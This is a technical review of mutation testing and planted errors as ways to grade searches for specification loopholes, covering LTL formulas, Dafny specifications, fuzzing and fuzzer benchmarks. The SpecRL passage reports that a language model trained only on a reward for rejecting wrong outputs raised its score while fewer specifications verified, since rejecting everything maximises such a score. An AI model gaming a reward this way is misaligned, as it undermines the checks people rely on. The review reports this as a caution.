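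This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because learners could choose only among the errors the tutor offered. The tutor offered no Bad Prop errors, for example, but had seven rules for generating Bad State Quantification errors. It also adapts to each learner. If someone seems to have the Implicit G misconception, it generates more formulas with a G, so they have more chances to repeat the mistake. The 23.4% also includes questions about whether a trace satisfies a formula, so it isn't comparable to the 47% who wrote the wrong formula in round 2.

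The tutor's data could still show which errors look right to a learner, but only by counting how often each option appeared as well as how often learners chose it. Offering some syntactic mutants alongside the conceptual ones would also help. In their talk *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad and colleagues ask whether misconception-based mutants make better wrong options than syntactic ones, but a limited search found no published comparison.

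### Formulas that people really wrote

An experimenter can also use people's wrong formulas as mutants instead of generating mutants by rule. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* when they tested PICK. The tool shows people traces on which candidate formulas for an English sentence disagree, two at a time, and they accept or reject each trace or say they are unsure. PICK eliminates a candidate after two judgements against it. An earlier version did so after one, and many people eliminated every candidate.

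For the LTL test, the candidates were the formulas that people with LTL training had written for three sentences in the earlier studies. Fifty crowdworkers, who needed no knowledge of LTL and saw only traces, ended up with the correct formula in 84 of 150 attempts (56.0%). The trained people had been right on the same sentences in 43.3% of cases in one study and 44.0% in the other. Nearly all of the crowdworkers' advantage came from the sentence about red being on exactly once, and the differences on the other two sentences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours PICK because its candidates always included the correct formula, whereas the trained people had to come up with it themselves.

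The same lists of candidates contain 16 wrong formulas, which are examples of real errors. One isn't valid LTL as printed, because its U has only one operand. Of the other 15, 13 accept at least one trace that the correct formula rejects, so they could open a loophole. For the sentence about red being on exactly once, G(red → X G¬red) allows red never to come on, and F red allows it to come on repeatedly. Ten of the 13 accept every trace they should, and the other three also reject some traces that they should accept.

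The remaining two are stricter. One, (G red) U (G¬red), was written for a light that stays on for zero or more states and then goes off for good, but it accepts only traces in which red is never on.

This share is much higher than one would expect from the tutor's table, in which 9 of the 26 rules tighten a formula. The sample is small, covers only three sentences and counts each formula once, however many people wrote it. But it agrees with the code book's counts, in which most of the common errors left something out.

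PICK also provides some evidence about how people review a search's findings. In a separate test with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, one task had no correct candidate. All the candidates were rejected by 70% of participants who judged examples and could see the candidates, 66% of those who judged examples without seeing the candidates, and only 26% of those who just read the candidates. However, in a test with access-control policies, where every task had a correct candidate, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely to reject all the candidates as people who just read them. An auditor who uses concrete traces may therefore catch more faulty specifications but also raise more false alarms.

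Two recent systems find such traces with automata. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) first tries every trace up to a fixed length and, given an environment, keeps only the feasible ones. If none separates two candidates, it builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces on which they disagree. If the candidates are a mutant and its reference, these traces include any loopholes. For a given candidate, *NeuroSTAR* (2026) finds traces that only it accepts, or that it rejects and another candidate accepts, and uses them as feedback to refine the formulas.

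### Choosing the mixture

An experimenter who wants planted errors to resemble real ones can plant them in proportion to how often people make them. Excluding the Reasonable Variant and Unlabeled cases, the original study has 182 labels for written formulas. Matching the proportions of those labels in a set of 40 mutants would give about 14 for Implicit G, 9 for Other Implicit, 5 for Bad State Quantification, 4 each for Bad Prop and Bad State Index, and 3 for Implicit F, with 1 left over for the rare labels. The warehouse specification has only two Gs to remove, so the experimenter would need many specifications to make 14 different Implicit G mutants.

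The mixture of error types can change the detection rate considerably. Suppose a search finds 90% of the loopholes opened by a missing G and 40% of the others. The same search would have a detection rate of 45% if 10% of the mutants with loopholes have a missing G, and 57.5% if 35% of them do. It therefore makes sense to report a separate rate for each type of error, so that readers can calculate the overall rate for whatever mixture they think is realistic.

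The counts come from students and researchers translating single sentences about a few lights or the parts of a locomotive. Professional engineers working on long specifications may make different errors. They may also catch many missing Gs when they run the system, so the mix of errors that remain could be quite different.

Language models are another source of errors. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, use models to translate requirements into formal specifications and describe the results as often incorrect. Gordon expects models to have trouble with the same features of English as people do, and Prasad and colleagues suggest that a model trained on human formulas might reproduce human misconceptions, but neither tested this. An experimenter auditing formulas written by a model would do better to collect a few hundred of its translations,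 label the wrong ones with the same code book, and plant each type of error in the proportion found.

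## Mutating the specifications of verified programs

Programmers who want to prove their code correct usually attach conditions to each function instead of using temporal logic. A *precondition* states what the inputs must satisfy, and a *postcondition* states what the outputs must satisfy. Dafny's verifier checks code against these conditions, so faulty code can pass if the conditions require too little of it. Published verified systems are therefore a good place to look for specification errors that careful authors missed.

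### A sorting routine that returns nothing

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) starts with a sorting specification like the one in the earlier example, which requires the output to be in order but doesn't tie it to the input. Given 1, 6, 7, 2, a routine could return the list 1, 42, 100 or an empty list, and Dafny would accept the proof. The specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

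An author can also require too much. If the second condition were that the output must equal the input, only lists already in order could meet both conditions. A correct sorting routine would then fail verification, and the author might spend days looking for a bug in the code, but the overly strict condition would not create a loophole.

### Looking for a stricter specification that still passes

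IronSpec's mutation tool needs a specification, a program and a finished proof. It applies one of its nine mutation operators at a time. Most swap one symbol for another, such as a comparison, an arithmetic operator or a variable name. Goldweber and colleagues added two for Dafny. One turns "is in the set" into "is not in the set", and the other edits expressions that refer to a value from before the function ran.

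Each mutant then goes through three filters:

1. The verifier tries to prove that the original specification implies the mutant. If it succeeds, the mutant is equivalent or looser, and the tool discards it. The program already satisfies the original, so it must also satisfy anything looser.
2. The tool discards mutants that make the specification *vacuous*. For example, if an edit makes A impossible in "if A then B", every program satisfies the result.
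3. The tool reruns the whole proof with the mutated specification. If the proof fails, it discards the mutant.

A mutant that survives all three filters is a hint that the original specification is too weak. The first filter removes exactly the mutants that mattered for the warehouse robot, because the experimenter in that case trusted the reference and was testing a search, whereas here the original specification is in doubt.

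In the sorting example, one mutant requires each number to be strictly less than the next. The routine that returns an empty list satisfies it, since an empty list has no neighbours to compare. A developer who sees the routine satisfy this mutant should be suspicious, because a correct routine must be able to return a list with two 5s in it, which would violate the mutant.

With a correct sorting routine and the same weak specification, the tool reported no survivors. Goldweber and colleagues attribute this to extra loop invariants in the proof, which are hints to the verifier about what stays true on each pass through a loop. A more basic obstacle is that the specification lacks a whole clause about the input, and none of the nine operators adds a clause. The team also tested five other small specifications with planted weaknesses, and for those the tool found survivors even when the program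 was correct.

Some surviving mutants are stricter than others, so the tool shows the developer only the strictest in each related group. No tool can decide whether the program should be allowed the behaviours that the original specification accepts and the mutant rejects, so the developer looks at them and decides.

### Ten planted errors in a sorting specification

Goldweber and colleagues also write *spec-testing proofs*, small proofs about particular values. For the weak sorting specification, one such proof is meant to show that the specification rejects the output 42, 500 for the input 42, 1, 500. The verifier can't prove this, but that alone is inconclusive because verifiers often fail on true statements that need more explanation. The tester therefore tries to prove that the specification accepts the output. This proof passes, which confirms the error.

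To evaluate the method, the team wrote 70 of these proofs for five small specifications with planted errors. About half of the faulty versions were too strict and half too loose. The proofs exposed every planted error. Only 21 of the 70 needed extra explanation for the verifier, averaging 1.7 lines each.

For sorting, the team ran 21 proofs against 10 faulty specifications. Each faulty specification was exposed by at least one proof. Two proofs exposed none, because their test cases were so simple that all 10 faulty versions handled them correctly. Some errors showed up only in proofs that the specification rejects a wrong output, and others only in proofs that it accepts a correct one.

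This experiment comes close to measuring a detection rate because it counts how many planted specification errors a method exposes. If the ten errors were an independent random sample, the Wilson interval for 10 out of 10 would run from 72% to 100%. But the same team planted the errors and wrote the proofs, and the correct behaviour of a sorting routine is well known. Each proof also contains a behaviour that a person has already judged. The result therefore measures how well a set of examples exposes errors, much as Jovanovic and Sullivan evaluate test suites, and does not show how well a search would find behaviours that nobody has thought of.

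### Ten real errors in six systems

The team then applied all its methods to six verified systems built by others and found ten specification errors, which the developers confirmed. Each error allowed, or could have allowed, an unsafe program to pass its proof.

A much simpler method than mutation gave the first sign of five of the ten errors. This sanity check, about 300 lines of code, reads a function's conditions without running the verifier and raises an alarm if they ignore the inputs or leave some of the output unconstrained. Two of the errors were in Amazon's encryption library, where the postconditions for encrypting and decrypting were so loose that a function could satisfy them by returning a single zero byte for every input. Four of the five errors arose because the output was a record with many fields and the postconditions covered only some of them.

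The first sign of three of the five errors, all three in a blockchain protocol called QBFT, came from spec-testing proofs, and the first sign of the other two came from mutation. The table lists the parts of the real systems where mutants survived.

| Part of the specification | Mutants | Survivors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| QBFT, network's starting state | 44 | 3 | 0 |
| QBFT, adversary's actions | 197 | 7 | 7 |
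| QBFT, adversary's starting state | 35 | 4 | 4 |
| Distributed validator, adversary's actions | 110 | 7 | 1 |
| File server, reading attributes | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| File server, writing | 119 | 3 | 1 |

In the file server, the surviving mutants showed that a program could return an error for every request and still pass, a weakness its developers already knew about. In the distributed validator, a group of computers that jointly carry out one participant's duties on the Ethereum blockchain, the surviving mutants pointed to mistakes in the description of what an attacker could do. The team built a counterexample in which one of these mistakes led to a safety violation.

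Goldweber and colleagues report 61 surviving mutants, of which 13, or about one in five, were false alarms. However, 36 of the 61 come from small specifications that already contained errors, and none of those were false alarms. Of the 25 from real systems, 13 were false alarms, nine pointed to the two confirmed errors, and three showed that part of QBFT's specification described data that nothing else used.

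Most of the false alarms occur because a proof that holds against a powerful attacker also holds against a weaker one, so a mutant that only limits the attacker always survives. Even these were useful, because some of QBFT's surviving mutants described a system with no attackers, or with attackers that did almost nothing, and this made the team wonder whether the original attacker was already too limited.

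The method is slow on large systems. Testing the 197 mutants of QBFT's adversary took 162 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers, because one run of the full proof takes about an hour. Understanding the file server's surviving mutants took a person one to two hours.

Nobody knows how many errors the six systems contained, so the ten that were found don't give a detection rate. The overlap between two searches can be used to estimate how many errors remain, but only if we know which errors each method finds on its own. The paper reports only which method flagged each error first.

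### Three errors that cancelled out

QBFT lets a group of computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even when an attacker controls some of them. Computers endorse a block with signatures called *commit seals*, and a block needs enough seals before anyone commits to it. The specification contains a safety property, that the chain stays consistent, and a description of what the attacker can do. The three errors were:

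- The attacker was too weak. It could copy seals out of some kinds of message but not others. If it received a proposal with a full set of seals, it couldn't reuse them in a message announcing a new block, though a real attacker could.
- The attacker was too strong. It could send a proposal containing the seals of honest computers without ever having received those seals. In effect it could forge signatures, which the protocol assumes to be impossible.
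- The function that supplies new blocks had almost no conditions on its result, so even an honest computer could propose a block that already had a full set of seals.

The proof passed with all three errors in place. Forged seals are dangerous only if they help somebody commit a block, and the limit on copying seals stopped the attacker from using them that way. When the team removed the limit, the proof failed, and they constructed a run that violated the safety property.

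Suppose an experimenter plants these errors one at a time in the repaired specification, which serves as the reference. With only the forging error, the proof fails immediately. With only the limit on copying, the proof passes, but a spec-testing proof can reveal that the attacker can't do something it should be able to do. Neither mutant reproduces what happened in QBFT, where the proof passed even though the attacker could forge signatures.

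This is a counterexample to the coupling effect, because a developer who relies on a failed proof to reveal errors would catch the forging error alone but miss it in combination with another error.

The same thing could happen to the warehouse robot. Suppose a corridor is the only entrance to the human zone. The author forgets the clause G¬h and also bans the robot from the corridor by mistake. The robot can't reach the zone, so the specification has no loophole for a search to find. Later, somebody deletes the ban because it seems unnecessary, and the robot starts taking the shortcut.

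A detection rate leaves out such pairs because they have no reachable loophole. An experimenter could measure them separately by planting one loosening edit and one tightening edit, then keeping the pairs where removing the tightening edit opens a loophole. Forty single mutants make 780 pairs, so the experimenter would have to test a sample. Searching for bad runs of the whole system would find nothing in these pairs. The QBFT proofs succeeded because they tested each of the attacker's steps separately.

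### Planting errors in the program

Goldweber and colleagues mutated specifications because specifications are shorter than programs and a verifier can often compare two of them automatically. Several other tools mutate the program or model instead, so a mutant survives if it still satisfies the specification.

Amaral and colleagues do this for Dafny with 40 mutation operators. They adapted 30 from tools for other programming languages and derived the other 10 from real repairs. In public Dafny projects, they read 1,475 changes whose descriptions suggested a bug fix, and reversed the edits that seemed to fix common mistakes. The resulting operators include swapping two arguments, replacing one variable with another of the same type, and exchanging neighbouring statements.

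They made 118,458 mutants of 794 programs. The specifications caught an average of 82% of each program's mutants, excluding those that didn't compile or ran out of time. The figure for all mutants pooled together is 72%, because the specifications of programs with many mutants tended to catch a smaller share of them.

These figures may be too high or too low. They count equivalent mutants as misses. Amaral and colleagues inspected 284 survivors from 24 files, which took one person eight hours. They judged 157 equivalent and couldn't decide about 50. The other 77 all came from five weak specifications. In the other direction, an edit to a loop can make the verifier fail just because the loop invariants no longer fit, so the score counts a catch even if the new program still meets the specification.

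One of the five weak specifications was for a function that returns the elements common to two arrays. It required every returned element to be in both arrays, so a mutant that never added any elements to the result passed. Another was for a function that inserts a value into a search tree. It required the result to be a valid search tree, but didn't require the new value to be in it.

These errors resemble the empty sorted list and the file server that always returns an error. In each case, the author ruled out some wrong answers but forgot to require the right one. Deleting F d from the warehouse specification would have the same effect, since a robot that stays out of the zone, charges when it has to and never delivers anything would satisfy the rest. None of the six errors planted earlier removes the required result in this way, so a fuller set should include this deletion.

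The specifications caught fewer of the errors modelled on real repairs. Of the mutants from the 10 new operators, 31.5% survived, compared with 24.4% of the others. Equivalent mutants may explain part of this gap, because swapping two neighbouring statements often leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, and 60% of the mutants made this way survived. Stronger evidence is that the new operators produced 18% of all the mutants but 25 of the 77 survivors (32%) that revealed a weak specification. This evidence is still thin because the sample contained only five weak specifications.

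Cordy and colleagues mutate models written for a model checker and test them against LTL specifications. Their first case is a controller for a mine's water pump, with 12 formulas. The second is a model of software used at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with 17 formulas. The specifications caught about 61% of the pump's 88 mutants and 40% of the 406 for CERN. (The pump's published percentages fit 96 mutants better than 88.)

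No single formula caught more than 34% of the pump's mutants, so the formulas covered different errors. Two formulas caught none. For the CERN model, the best formula caught 36% and all 17 together caught only 40%, so the formulas mostly caught the same mutants and left the same parts of the model unconstrained.

Cordy and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and removed only the most obvious equivalent mutants, such as edits to print statements. If 55% of the survivors were equivalent, as in the sample that Amaral and colleagues inspected, the scores would rise to about 78% and 60%. That percentage comes from a different language and a different kind of program, so it can't be used to correct the scores, but it illustrates how much they depend on the unknown share of equivalent mutants. Cordy's team plans to turn survivors into new formulas automatically, but warns that a specification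 built this way could end up restating every detail of the model.

### Tests as referee

Someone still has to decide whether a surviving mutant reveals a mistake in the specification or behavior that the author meant to allow. Ji and Xu's *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing* uses the program's ordinary tests to make part of this decision. If a mutated program satisfies the specification but fails a test, the test checks a requirement that the specification lacks. The tests serve as a reference, like φ in the robot experiment, but cover only a few inputs.

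The first case was the Diem Payment Network, a set of programs for a digital currency, which had 404 places to mutate. Sixteen mutants survived. Thirteen revealed omissions in the specifications, which the developers corrected. Of the other three, one was equivalent to the original program, and two differed from it in ways the specification was meant to allow.

In the most serious case, the program should have increased a counter by 1 after each transaction, but a mutant that increased it by 0 passed verification. Without the increase, an attacker could resubmit an old transaction. A unit test caught the mutant, so nobody had to work out whether the omission was deliberate.

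Amazon's implementation of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, had 6,772 places to mutate. Trying every combination was impossible, so Ji and Xu borrowed a method from fuzzers. Their tool favours mutants that produce fewer verification errors than the version they came from, and mutates those again. In 72 hours it found 348 mutants that passed verification. Ji and Xu examined 22 of them and confirmed that 21 revealed blind spots in the specification. They had favoured mutants that failed tests when choosing the 22, so this proportion cannot be used to estimate how many of the other 326 reveal blind spots.

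The tests settled 10 of the 16 cases in the payment network and 16 of the 22 in the TLS code. A person had to judge the rest. The method doesn't work for IronSpec's mutants, because the program stays the same, so its tests give the same results as before.

Ji and Xu also found errors that mask each other. One function in the TLS code checks that a block of memory is valid and then erases it. One edit made the function always report failure. A second edit swapped the two outcomes of the check, so the function erased invalid blocks and refused valid ones. Verification caught each edit when it was made alone. With both edits, the function skipped the check and erased every block, but it passed both verification and the tests.

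Only nine of the 348 survivors needed edits in more than one place, and trying every pair of places in the much smaller payment network revealed nothing new. Ji and Xu suspect that combinations matter more in larger programs. QBFT's errors fit that pattern, but two large systems are too few to confirm it.

### Grading a specification by the wrong outputs it rejects

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plants errors directly in a program's outputs to train language models to write Dafny specifications for existing programs. A verifier alone doesn't give enough feedback for this, because a postcondition that is always true passes verification for every program. SpecRL therefore runs each program on a few inputs, has a language model replace the outputs with plausible wrong ones, and counts how many of these a specification rejects.

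For example, a function might return the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 the right answer is 5, and the planted wrong answers are 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. For the empty list the planted wrong answer is 99. A specification that covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects only 3, so it scores 1/4. If it also requires the result to be one of the elements, it scores 3/4. To reject all four, the specification also needs a clause about the empty list.

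During training, a model earns a reward of 0.05 for producing readable code, 0.15 if the code compiles, 0.30 if the verifier accepts it, and up to 0.50 depending on the share of wrong outputs rejected. Huang and colleagues built about 58,000 wrong outputs for 5,002 programs for around $250. Their largest model has 7 billion parameters. On 232 contest programs, with eight attempts per program, training raised the share of wrong outputs rejected from 21.4% to 27.0% and the share of programs verified from 11.2% to 16.8%.

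Huang and colleagues trained a smaller model without the reward for verification and without requiring a specification to verify before it could earn the rejection reward. The rejection score rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer programs passed verification than before reinforcement learning. The easiest way to maximise a score based only on wrong outputs is to reject every output, so the warehouse mutant with G d, which accepts no run, would get a perfect score. Anyone who uses planted errors to improve a specification therefore also has to check that it still accepts correct behaviour.

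A specification can also score high without matching its author's intent. Huang and colleagues treat whatever the program returns as correct, so if the program has a bug, a specification scores higher for rejecting the right answer.

Their comparison with a different reward shows a further problem with references. The task was to specify a function that looks for a named item in a list and returns whether it found one. The dataset's reference specification required a matching item to exist whenever the answer was "found" but put no condition on the answer "not found", so a function that always returned "not found" would satisfy it. The reference rejected 2 of the 8 planted outputs.

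In training, one group of models earned full marks for any specification provably at least as strong as the reference. This group's example specification also required the answer "found" when the first item matched, and it rejected 5 of 8. It already earned full marks, so training did not reward strengthening it further. The specification that came from training on wrong outputs required "found" exactly when some item matched, and it rejected all 8.

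A weakness in the robot's reference φ would go unnoticed in the same way.

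## Planted bugs and real bugs in ordinary software

Version-control systems store every change to a program, and bug trackers often record which fault a change repaired. Researchers can use these records to recover the faulty program, the repaired program, and a test that fails on the first and passes on the second. Running planted bugs through the same tests as real ones is the most direct way to check whether the planted bugs are realistic.

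### Thirty-eight real faults in one program

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, studied eight C programs. The largest, Space, came from the European Space Agency and has 5,905 lines. Its developers had corrected 38 faults in it during testing and use. The other seven programs have 137 to 513 lines and contain artificial faults, which ten people wrote by hand and tried to make realistic. The team made mutants of each program by changing a constant, swapping an operator, negating a decision or deleting a statement. They then drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests per program and counted how many mutants and faults each set detected.

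On Space, the average test set detected 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults. If the same were true of loopholes, the seeding estimate's assumption that planted and native errors are equally easy to find would be nearly right. On the seven small programs, the average detection rate was 6 to 34 percentage points higher for mutants than for hand-written faults, with the largest gap being 97% versus 63%.

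Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants are a fair substitute for real faults, while hand-written faults are too hard to detect. The evidence for the second claim is poor. The people who built the small programs had thrown out about 38% of their candidate faults because 350 or more tests detected them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, in *Mutations*, object that this selection makes it impossible to tell whether hand-written faults are harder to detect in general.

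The first claim has better support, but that support comes from one program. When Namin and Kakarla later repeated the work on Space with a different mutation tool, they found only a weak correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults. Andrews and colleagues also treated a mutant as equivalent to the original program if no test in their collection detected it. Some of those mutants were probably just hard to detect, and leaving them out makes mutants look easier to detect than they are.

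One of their suggestions, which is useful for loophole searches, is to get errors that are hard to detect by generating mutants by rule and discarding those that many tests detect. Other people can repeat that procedure exactly, which they can't do with errors that someone thought up. But the remaining mutants were chosen for being hard to detect, so their detection rate doesn't show how hard real errors are to find.

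### When a mutant is coupled to a fault

Matching average detection rates don't show that individual mutants resemble individual faults. The test sets for Space detected between 65% and 82% of the mutants but between 53% and 97% of the real faults, so two sets with the same mutation score could differ a lot on real faults. With only 38 real faults, each one shifts the result by nearly three percentage points, so part of that spread is unavoidable.

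A closer check is to see whether the test that exposes a fault also exposes a mutant that the earlier tests missed. Suppose a shop delivers free on orders of £50 or more, but a programmer writes "more than 50" by mistake. The existing tests use orders of £20 and £80, so they pass. After a customer complains, the programmer repairs the program and adds a test with an order of exactly £50. Changing "50 or more" to "more than 50" in the repaired program then creates a mutant that the new test detects and the two old ones miss. The fault is *coupled* to the mutant, and a tester who had seen the mutant survive the old tests would have had a reason to write the missing one.

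Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, ran this check on five open-source Java programs totaling 321,000 lines. They started from 1,179 recorded repairs and dropped those they couldn't compile, reproduce with a test, or separate from unrelated changes, which left 357 faults. For each fault they built pairs of test suites that differ only by the test that exposes the fault. They then made 230,000 mutants of the repaired programs, in the parts of the code that the repairs touched, and ran both suites on them.

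For 73% of the faults, the suite with the extra test detected more mutants. That figure can mislead, because a new test that reaches code no earlier test ran will detect almost any mutant planted there. Among the 222 pairs where the extra test reached new code, the mutation score rose in 94%, and the test detected 28 new mutants on average. Among the 258 pairs where it did not, the score rose in only 59%, and the test detected two new mutants on average. So when a fault is in code that the tests already run, very few mutants represent it, and often none do.

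Later work gives similar results. *Long Term Effects of Mutation Testing*, a Google study of about 15 million mutants and a set of past repairs, concludes that mutation testing would have reported a surviving mutant for changes that introduced real bugs, in time to prevent them. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compares 32,002 mutants from 31 operators with 144 real faults. About half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only about one mutant in ten was strongly coupled to a fault.

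### Faults that no mutant imitates

Just and colleagues read through the 95 faults that had no coupled mutant. A stronger version of an existing operator would have helped with 25 of them. Six of those 25 came from swapping two arguments of the same type, an edit that Amaral and colleagues' tool for Dafny now makes. Another seven faults needed a new operator, such as one that drops a call to a function that cleans up text. For the other 63, about one in six of all the faults studied, they could think of no suitable operator.

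| Kind of fault | Cases | Example or typical repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm | 37 | Developers rewrote or reworked the method |
| Code that should not be there | 7 | The repair deletes a special case |
| Wrong but related function | 5 | The program fetched a percentage instead of a cumulative percentage |
| Numerical error | 4 | The program tested u × v = 0 instead of testing u and v separately |
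| Missing safeguard at one place | 4 | The code reads a value directly instead of through a function that checks it |
| Broken rule of a library | 3 | A lookup table used keys that can't be compared reliably |
| One specific wrong value | 3 | A table listed the wrong character for a code |

The numerical example shows why tests that detect every mutant can still miss a real fault. If u and v are both extremely small, the computer rounds their product to zero, even though neither is zero. The repaired program checks whether u = 0 or v = 0. Ordinary tests, in which only u, only v or neither is zero, detect the usual mutants of that line. A test with two tiny numbers exposes the real fault but detects no further mutant, because the repaired line treats tiny numbers like any other non-zero numbers.

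All of this evidence comes from faults that somebody noticed, recorded and could reproduce with an automated test. Just and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to other faults.

### What real repairs look like

Gopinath and colleagues compared the text of mutants with the text of repairs. They collected the histories of about 5,400 open-source projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell, and trained a classifier that identified bug fixes with 79% accuracy. They measured the size of each change as the average of the number of tokens removed and the number added. A token is the smallest meaningful unit of code, such as a name, a number or an operator. Replacing count = count + 1 with i++ removes five tokens and adds two, so its size is 3.5.

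A standard mutation operator changes one token, whereas the typical change in a real repair involved three or four in all four languages. Depending on the language, between 19% and 35% of the changed passages in bug fixes involved at most one token, and about 80% involved five or fewer. Negations and swaps of binary operators, which mutation testers favour, were also rare, making up at most 0.3% and less than 0.1% of the changes in bug fixes. Replacing one variable with another was common, at 10% to 32%.

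Based on this evidence, Gopinath and colleagues reject the textual form of the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that real faults look like mutants. They also point out that mutation testing doesn't strictly need this hypothesis. The difference in appearance doesn't matter if tests that detect one-token errors also detect most real faults.

The coupling results suggest that this is often the case. Swapped comparisons and logical connectives are rare in repairs, yet Just and colleagues found these mutants, along with deleted statements, coupled to real faults more often than other mutants. Their plausible explanation is that many of these edits fall inside conditions, and a test must be more thorough to notice them than to run the line. A test that checks exactly where a condition changes from true to false will also catch many longer mistakes.

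A planted bug can resemble a real one in its text without behaving like it. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* criticises the use of textual measures, such as the number of tokens changed, to guide many newer methods for planting faults, and examines whether such faults are suitable for judging tests. For a loophole search, realistic behaviour matters more than realistic text, unless the search reads the text of the specification.

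### Larger test suites find more of everything

Even if mutants are coupled to faults, a higher mutation score may go with more real faults found only because larger test suites raise both. Suppose a program has 100 tests and 100 mutants, each test detects a single, different mutant, and one of the tests also exposes a real bug. Many test suites are drawn at random, half with 10 tests and half with 50. The small suites detect 10% of the mutants and have a 10% chance of exposing the bug, while the large ones detect 50% and have a 50% chance. Over all the suites, the correlation between mutation score and finding the bug is 0.44. But suites of the same size all have the same score, whether or not they expose the bug, so the score only measures how many tests a suite has.

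Just and colleagues found a moderate or strong correlation between how well a test suite detects planted bugs and how well it detects real ones, using some 35,000 automatically generated suites. They controlled for how much code each suite runs, but not for the number of tests. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, repeated the analysis with 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults from four C programs. For each fault they drew 10,000 suites of varying size, then 10,000 at each of several fixed sizes. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, but they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 in both languages when size was fixed.

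Papadakis and colleagues also compared the tests that detect each individual mutant with the tests that detect the fault. They measured similarity as the number of tests that detect both, divided by the square root of the product of the two counts. If four tests detect the fault, nine detect the mutant and three detect both, the similarity is 3/√(4 × 9) = 0.5. For half of the faults, the most similar mutant had a similarity of at least 0.9, but only about 1% of all mutants had a similarity above 0.5. So there are usually mutants that represent the fault well, but the mutation score also counts a great many that are unrelated to it.

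Papadakis and colleagues found a more favourable result in the same data when they compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores at each size with random suites of that size. For 138 of the Java faults and 59 of the C faults, the top suites were significantly more likely to detect the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C. They conclude that mutants are good guidance for improving a test suite but unreliable as a substitute for real faults in experiments. An experimenter who ranks loophole searches by detection rate is using mutants as a substitute for real faults.

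There are two reasons not to read the low correlations too pessimistically. First, random suites of the same size, drawn from the same pool, tend to have similar mutation scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers the correlation. Scores may differ much more between a fuzzer and a learning agent. Second, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* that test-suite size is not a confounding variable. There is a case for this, because a tester who writes tests until every mutant is dead ends up with more tests as a result of using mutants, so holding the size fixed removes part of the benefit. They also propose a method, probabilistic coupling, for estimating how well a set of test goals represents a given set of real faults.

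The budget of runs or training steps in a loophole search corresponds to the size of a test suite. A search with ten times the budget will usually find more planted errors and more real ones, even if the two kinds are nothing alike. To show that detection rates for planted errors predict success on real loopholes, a study therefore has to compare searches with equal budgets. The dispute about size also applies to Mills's test, in which the tester searches until every planted error turns up. The planted errors determine when that search stops, and fixing the budget beforehand would remove one of the benefits of planting them.

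### Bugs planted for fuzzers

Fuzzer benchmarks are the closest parallel to grading a loophole search, because a fuzzer has to find the bad inputs itself. The people who built these benchmarks also had too few known errors.

Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016) addressed it with *LAVA*, a tool that inserts memory bugs into C programs. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the program on an ordinary input and tracks where each byte of the input ends up.
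2. It picks bytes that the program copies into a variable but hardly uses, such as a field in a file header that no decision depends on.
3. It finds a later point in the same run where the program reads or writes memory, and inserts code there that corrupts the memory address if the chosen bytes equal a particular value.
4. It writes that value into the original input, which now triggers the bug.

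Each bug therefore comes with an input that proves it is reachable. This keeps unreachable bugs out of the denominator, which required a model checker in the warehouse example. If four bytes must have chosen values, a random input triggers the bug about once in 4.3 billion tries, so the bugs also look hard to find.

LAVA bugs were hard to find in only one way. Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues (2019) built *REDQUEEN*, a fuzzer that watches which values a program compares its input with and writes those values into the input. This gets past the comparison in most LAVA bugs, and REDQUEEN found more bugs in a widely used set of LAVA programs than the set's own list contained. The technique is also useful on real programs, where such comparisons are common. But after REDQUEEN, a high score on those LAVA programs mostly showed that a fuzzer could get past this kind of comparison. Planted errors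 in specifications could have the same problem. If every mutant lacks one G, a search that tries putting a G in front of each clause and looks for the difference will score very well, but its score will be little evidence of how well it finds any other kind of error.

*Magma*, by Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), uses real bugs instead of artificial ones. It takes bugs that developers had fixed in seven widely used open-source targets and puts them back into recent versions of the code. A check at each bug records whether an input has reached the faulty line and whether it has met the condition that triggers the fault. A benchmark user can therefore tell whether a fuzzer never reached the bug, reached it only with harmless values, or triggered it without noticing. Restoring each bug takes expert labour, and a restored bug may no longer be reachable if the code around it has changed.

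Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of bug in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The programs contained many inserted bugs and 50 organic ones, which programmers had made by accident and which were later listed in a public register of vulnerabilities. The fuzzers found many inserted bugs but none of the organic ones.

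On these data, Mills's estimator puts the number of native errors at zero, although there were at least 50. The fuzzers found no native errors, so the estimate is zero whatever share of the planted bugs they detected.

Bundt and colleagues suggest that the inserted bugs were easier to find because of their location. These bugs lay close to the main path, the part of the program that fuzzers reach easily, while the organic bugs lay much further away. LAVA is likely to put bugs near the main path because it chooses places that an ordinary input already visits. Newer versions of the insertion tools had made the bugs harder to find, but they were still much easier than the organic ones. An experimenter who plants errors only in clauses that every warehouse run exercises would repeat the mistake, since unnoticed errors are more likely in a neglected rule about a rare event, such as a fire alarm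 during charging.

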